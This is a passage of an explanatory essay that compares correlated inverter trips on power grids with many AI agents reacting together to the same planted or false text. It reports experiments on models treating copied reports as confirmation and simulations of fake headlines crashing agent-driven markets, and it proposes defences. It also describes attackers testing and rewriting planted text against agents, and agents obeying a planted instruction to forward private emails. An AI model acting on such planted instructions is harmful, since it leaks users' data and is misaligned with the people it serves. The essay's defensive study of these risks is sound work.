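Inverters can make the same mistake even when their inputs differ, and so can AI models. At Blue Cut, inverters at different distances from the fault received different waves, and many calculated a frequency that was too low. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a similar problem among agents that read a common feed. The agents could explain a rumour in different ways while all relying on the same unverified connection between facts. They accepted the rumour more than half of the time under majority voting, and acceptance also stayed above half when a judge reviewed their reports, even though the judge could read the original material.

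Ordinary operation can hide the weakness in both cases. An inverter with a bad trip setting works normally until a fault distorts the wave, and trading assistants can look independent on days without a rumour. Even known weaknesses can persist. NERC and WECC's *Multiple Solar PV Disturbances in CAISO* (2022) describes four more events in California in the summer of 2021, five years after Blue Cut. Each event reduced output at 27 to 33 solar plants by a combined 511 to 765 MW. NERC and WECC blamed a lack of performance requirements. Plant owners had to document that their settings complied with the standard, but nobody had to show that a plant kept working during a fault.

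### Where the comparison fails

A fault reaches every inverter in a region almost at once, and protective equipment usually clears it within a tenth of a second. A web page can gain readers over hours or days, which leaves time for a correction. If assistants read the Rotterdam story at an even rate over 24 hours and the news site corrects it after two hours, only one in 12 reads the false version. News feeds and scheduled fetches can shorten the reading period to minutes.

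The fault also ends by itself. An inverter may stay off afterward, but it doesn't respond to the same voltage dip again days later. Text saved in an agent's memory or checklist can influence the agent again, even after the source has changed.

A repair that works against grid faults may lose its effect against someone who plants text for AI agents, because an attacker can test the text on the agents first and rewrite it when developers add a defence. Faults such as lightning strikes are not designed around an inverter's settings.

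Finally, inverters that respond to a fault do so in much the same way, by stopping their supply of power, so their responses add up. Instances with different tasks, like the cook's and the trader's assistants, may respond to the same text in unrelated ways. The comparison therefore works best when instances have similar tasks or when planted text specifies what to do.

### Five repairs and their counterparts

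The table matches four grid repairs and one from ordinary software with their nearest AI counterparts.

| Repair | How it works | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a frequency trip | The inverter trips only if the reading lasts | Wait for a second, independent source |
| Faster return after a pause | The grid goes without the power for less time | Set the doubtful report aside and continue the task |
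| Ride-through standard | Plants must keep running through defined disturbances | Limit what an unconfirmed report can trigger |
| Spread trip points | Fewer plants disconnect at any one frequency | Vary the sources, or the evidence each instance needs |
| Random retry delays | Programs try again at different moments | Stagger the times at which instances act |

### A delay before acting

After Blue Cut, the manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed with California's grid operator to add a delay. According to NERC, the inverters would wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. The delay works because false readings end sooner than real changes in frequency. The fault at Blue Cut lasted about 42 milliseconds, while the small but real drop in the western grid's frequency took about seven minutes to recover. The drawback is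 that an inverter stays connected a few seconds longer when the frequency really is dangerous.

A false news report doesn't disappear after five seconds. If the trader's assistant waits ten minutes and looks again, the Rotterdam story will probably still be there, and other sites may have copied it. Waiting helps only if the assistant uses the time to find evidence that depends on whether the port is really closed. If every assistant waits exactly ten minutes and then believes the story anyway, they will still act together.

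The simulations in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* support waiting for a second source, but only if nearly every agent does it properly. When the check failed for a random 200 of 800 agents, the fake headline still crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs. Without any check, 200 agents were already enough to cause a crash in most runs. A safeguard that fails for a fixed share of agents therefore protects a large population less well than a small one.

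Checking the publisher's name isn't enough either. The real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release on a wire service. An agent that trusted the labels on those sources would probably have accepted all the hoaxes.

### Why a copied report adds no evidence

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the port is closed, which is odds of 1 to 9. A news site is four times as likely to report a closure when the port is closed as when it is open, so one report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. If an equally reliable second reporter checks with the port separately and also reports a closure, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. A site that automatically reprints the first report would carry it whether or not the port was closed, so the copy leaves the probability at 31%.

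Counting websites therefore gives the wrong answer. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a better rule for grading AI answers, which is to count "evidence roots". Two reports have different roots if they rely on separate reporting, measurements or data. Reprints, paraphrases and articles based on one press release share a root, and an article saying that several outlets have reported something adds no root.

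Copied news is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share was probably higher, because the sample left out most of the archive and therefore many of the copies.

They also tested whether AI models treat copies as confirmation. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, with one or more reports from invented outlets supporting each claim. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

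| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they have one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies strongly influenced the two smaller models, Llama and phi4, and the note that the copies shared a source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted most claims after one report. The rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 64% to 76% could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. An attacker can easily produce different wordings.

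The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject every false claim, but also every true claim about invented people. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning against the story, since it accepted most claims when given a single report without a note. All four models are now old, so current ones may count sources better.

A safer method is to remove the copies before they reach the model. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues gave each model only one report from every group of copies. The share of copied lies that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. The method also worked on real articles with inserted claims, where phi4's acceptance of copied lies fell from more than half to 9%, or to 34% when another model had reworded the copies and added invented details.

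Simply requiring reports from two separate groups worked badly. It blocked half of the true claims, because half of them had only one original source in the simulation. It also let through 57% of the copied lies. The detector recognised each copy with a probability of 92%, so the chance of missing at least one of ten copies was

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57.

Each missed copy looked like a new source, so an attacker could improve the odds by sending more copies.

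Rewritten copies are harder to find. The detector that compared wording caught none of the articles AI models had rewritten. A second test, which checked whether a report introduced new names and figures, caught 81% to 91% of them. It caught only 17% of the articles by journalists who had used the same source as another outlet, because journalists usually add their own details. Neither test can detect two sources that agree on a lie and write about it separately.

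True news often starts with one reporter, so waiting for an independent source delays the response to it. The delay may do less harm than it seems when many agents hold the same shares. Wang and Saxena simulated a true report that lowered a stock's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the automatic freeze and loss limits described earlier, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. These controls differ from a second-source rule, but the result shows that a slower response to true news can benefit the agents' owners.

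### A faster return to normal

Some inverters that paused during the Blue Cut fire took about two minutes to recover. NERC recommended limiting recovery time to five seconds, based on simulations of the western grid. In the worst case, one fault would affect about 7,200 MW of solar power. If all of those inverters tripped, the grid's frequency would fall to about 59.37 Hz, low enough to start cutting off customers automatically. If they paused and returned to full output within a second, it would fall only to about 59.84 Hz. A shorter response would do much less harm, even though the same inverters would still respond together.

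The simulations also tested lowering the voltage limit for pausing from 90% to 75% of normal, which reduced the affected power from 7,198 to 5,421 MW. For an AI agent, this would be like requiring stronger evidence before it interrupts its work.

An assistant can limit an interruption by setting a doubtful report aside and continuing with everything else. The trader's assistant could finish its notes on shipping companies, mark the Rotterdam story as unconfirmed and not trade the shares. A delivery assistant could keep booking ships while it checks with the port. If thousands of delivery assistants stopped booking instead, that could itself disrupt shipping.

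Little direct evidence supports this repair. The closest example is GPT-5.6 Luna's caution after the AP and Pentagon hoaxes. None of the experiments described so far measured how quickly agents return to normal after a correction. The repair also has a clear drawback, since an assistant that carries on after a true report may send goods to a closed port.

### Ride-through standards

NERC and WECC's investigators recommended in 2022 that a true ride-through standard replace PRC-024, whose limits many owners had misread. NERC's board adopted the new standard, PRC-029-1, in October 2024. That standard, NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* (2024), requires a solar plant to keep operating during a voltage dip for a minimum time that shortens as the dip deepens. The minimum is six seconds when voltage is below 90% of normal and 1.2 seconds when it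 is below 50%.

An inverter may stop supplying current only if the voltage falls below 10% of nominal and the inverter would otherwise trip. It must start again within five cycles (about 83 milliseconds) of the voltage recovering enough. After the voltage returns to its normal range, the plant generally has one second to restore its full output.

The standard also forbids settings based on instantaneous frequency readings. Plants typically measure frequency over three to six cycles. In the simplified formula for a phase jump, a backward jump of 10.8 degrees gave a false reading of 57 Hz over 10 milliseconds. Over three cycles, or 50 milliseconds, the same jump gives

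60 − 10.8 / (360 × 0.05) = 59.4 Hz.

That is well within the 58.8 to 61.2 Hz range in which a plant must run continuously. The text says that plants "may" trip outside the ride-through limits, so owners have less reason to think tripping is required.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US grid, approved PRC-029-1 in July 2025 (FERC, *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through*, 2025). The first compliance date was 1 October 2026 for plants that NERC counts as part of the main grid, and is 1 January 2027 for the other plants the standard covers. Some owners will probably miss these dates. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) explains that NERC has issued guidance on leniency because too few qualified manufacturers and vendors are available for the work.

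Older plants can be hard to fix. After Blue Cut, at least one manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. Under PRC-029-1, owners of existing plants can claim an exemption if the hardware can't meet the requirements and new software or settings wouldn't help.

The rules are still changing. NERC's *Statement on FERC July Open Meeting* lists two matters that FERC told NERC to consider, including the long gap between designing a plant and starting it up. According to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), a revised standard, PRC-029-2, passed an industry ballot in July 2026 with 88.12% approval. Rules for data centres are further behind. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that PJM was considering ride-through standards for them after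 the July disconnections in Virginia, and in November NERC and PJM were still sending proposals to FERC.

The nearest AI counterpart is a rule, enforced by ordinary software outside the model, that limits what an agent can do in response to an unconfirmed report. Trading firms already follow similar rules for older automated systems. Wang and Saxena note that US brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and that EU rules require a way to cancel all of an automated trader's unexecuted orders.

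These rules stop a trading system, whereas a ride-through standard keeps a solar plant running, but both are meant to make the less harmful action the default. A trading agent can usually hold its shares for ten minutes without much damage, but an agent that schedules hospital staff might cause harm by stopping. A general standard for AI agents would therefore need a safe default for each kind of task, which would take time to write and could be wrong in unusual cases.

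### Germany's spread-out trip points

Germany's grid normally runs at 50 Hz, and the frequency rises when there is too much power. Older German rules required small solar installations to disconnect at 50.2 Hz. The rule made sense when there were few of them, but once solar power had grown, a rise to that frequency could have disconnected far more power than the roughly 3,000 MW that continental Europe keeps ready for sudden losses.

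In 2012 the German government ordered a retrofit of around 300,000 installations. Depending on the equipment, technicians either gave inverters different trip points, up to 51.5 Hz, or set them to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. If 12,000 MW of solar power had trip points spread evenly from 50.3 to 51.5 Hz, each rise of 0.1 Hz within that range would disconnect 1,000 MW instead of all 12,000 MW at once. The retrofit didn't require the inverters to communicate.

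Spreading the trip points works because each disconnection reduces the power surplus that caused it, so the frequency can stop rising before most plants reach their limits. The same repair can fail when each response makes the problem worse. Suppose ten groups of trading agents sell after price falls of 1%, 2%, and so on up to 10%, and each group's sale lowers the price by another 1.5 percentage points. A 1% fall makes the first group sell, which increases the fall to 2.5% and triggers the next group, until all ten have sold. If each sale lowers the price by only 0.5 points, the fall stops at 1.5%.

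The two-stage disconnection of data centres in Virginia may have been an example of the harmful version. If PJM's explanation is right, the two groups had different limits, but the first group's disconnection pushed the voltage past the second group's limit.

An AI provider could also vary how much evidence each instance needs before it acts. The five investor personas had a similar effect in the simulated market but prevented crashes only in the smaller population.

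A provider could also vary the sources that instances read, which reduces each text's reach without changing the instances' thresholds. This worked for the trading agents that had no documents in common and for the commuters when only some of them received the warning. But halving the reach of the fake headline again helped only the smaller population.

Different outlets may share a source. In the news sample that Metales and colleagues studied, 835 groups of copies each appeared at six or more outlets. A provider that divided its assistants among six news sites could still give them all the same wire story. Varying the sources also means that when the news is right, some instances will read it late or in a less reliable version.

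### Random delays

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem when many programs lose contact with a server. If every program tries again after exactly ten seconds, the server gets all the requests at once and may fail again. A common solution is to make each program wait for a random time, and to increase the longest possible wait after every failure. After failure number *n*, the program chooses a time between zero and

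*b* × 2ⁿ seconds,

up to a fixed maximum, where *b* sets the scale. With *b* = 1, the wait after the fifth failure is between 0 and 32 seconds. Ten thousand programs that would otherwise return in the same second then send about 310 requests a second. Claude Code's staggered tasks protect Anthropic's servers in a similar way.

The same method can reduce timing overlap among AI instances. If *N* instances are due to act and the system can handle *R* actions a second, spreading the actions evenly takes *N*/*R* seconds. In the example of 6,000 assistants that recommend selling after a rumour, if the market can absorb ten sales a second, the sales must be spread over ten minutes, so the average assistant waits five minutes.

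Wang and Saxena provide the best evidence that timing matters. With 400 agents, varied decision times prevented most crashes after the fake headline and made crashes that started elsewhere less severe. In those crashes, the price fell by 9.2% without AI agents. It fell by 13.3% when 400 DeepSeek agents decided at intervals of 60 to 600 seconds, 17.3% when they all decided every 240 seconds, and 35.9% when they all decided every 60 seconds.

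Agents at the end of the queue lose more from the delay, because they respond late even when the news is true. The delay also gives each owner a reason to cheat, because the first agent to sell gets the best price. A broker or AI provider would probably have to enforce the delays for everyone.

Random delays work best when the danger comes from too many actions at once. They do little against a planted instruction to forward private emails, since 25 agents leak as much by forwarding them over a day as they would in a minute. Here the delay helps only if someone notices the attack and stops the remaining agents before they act.
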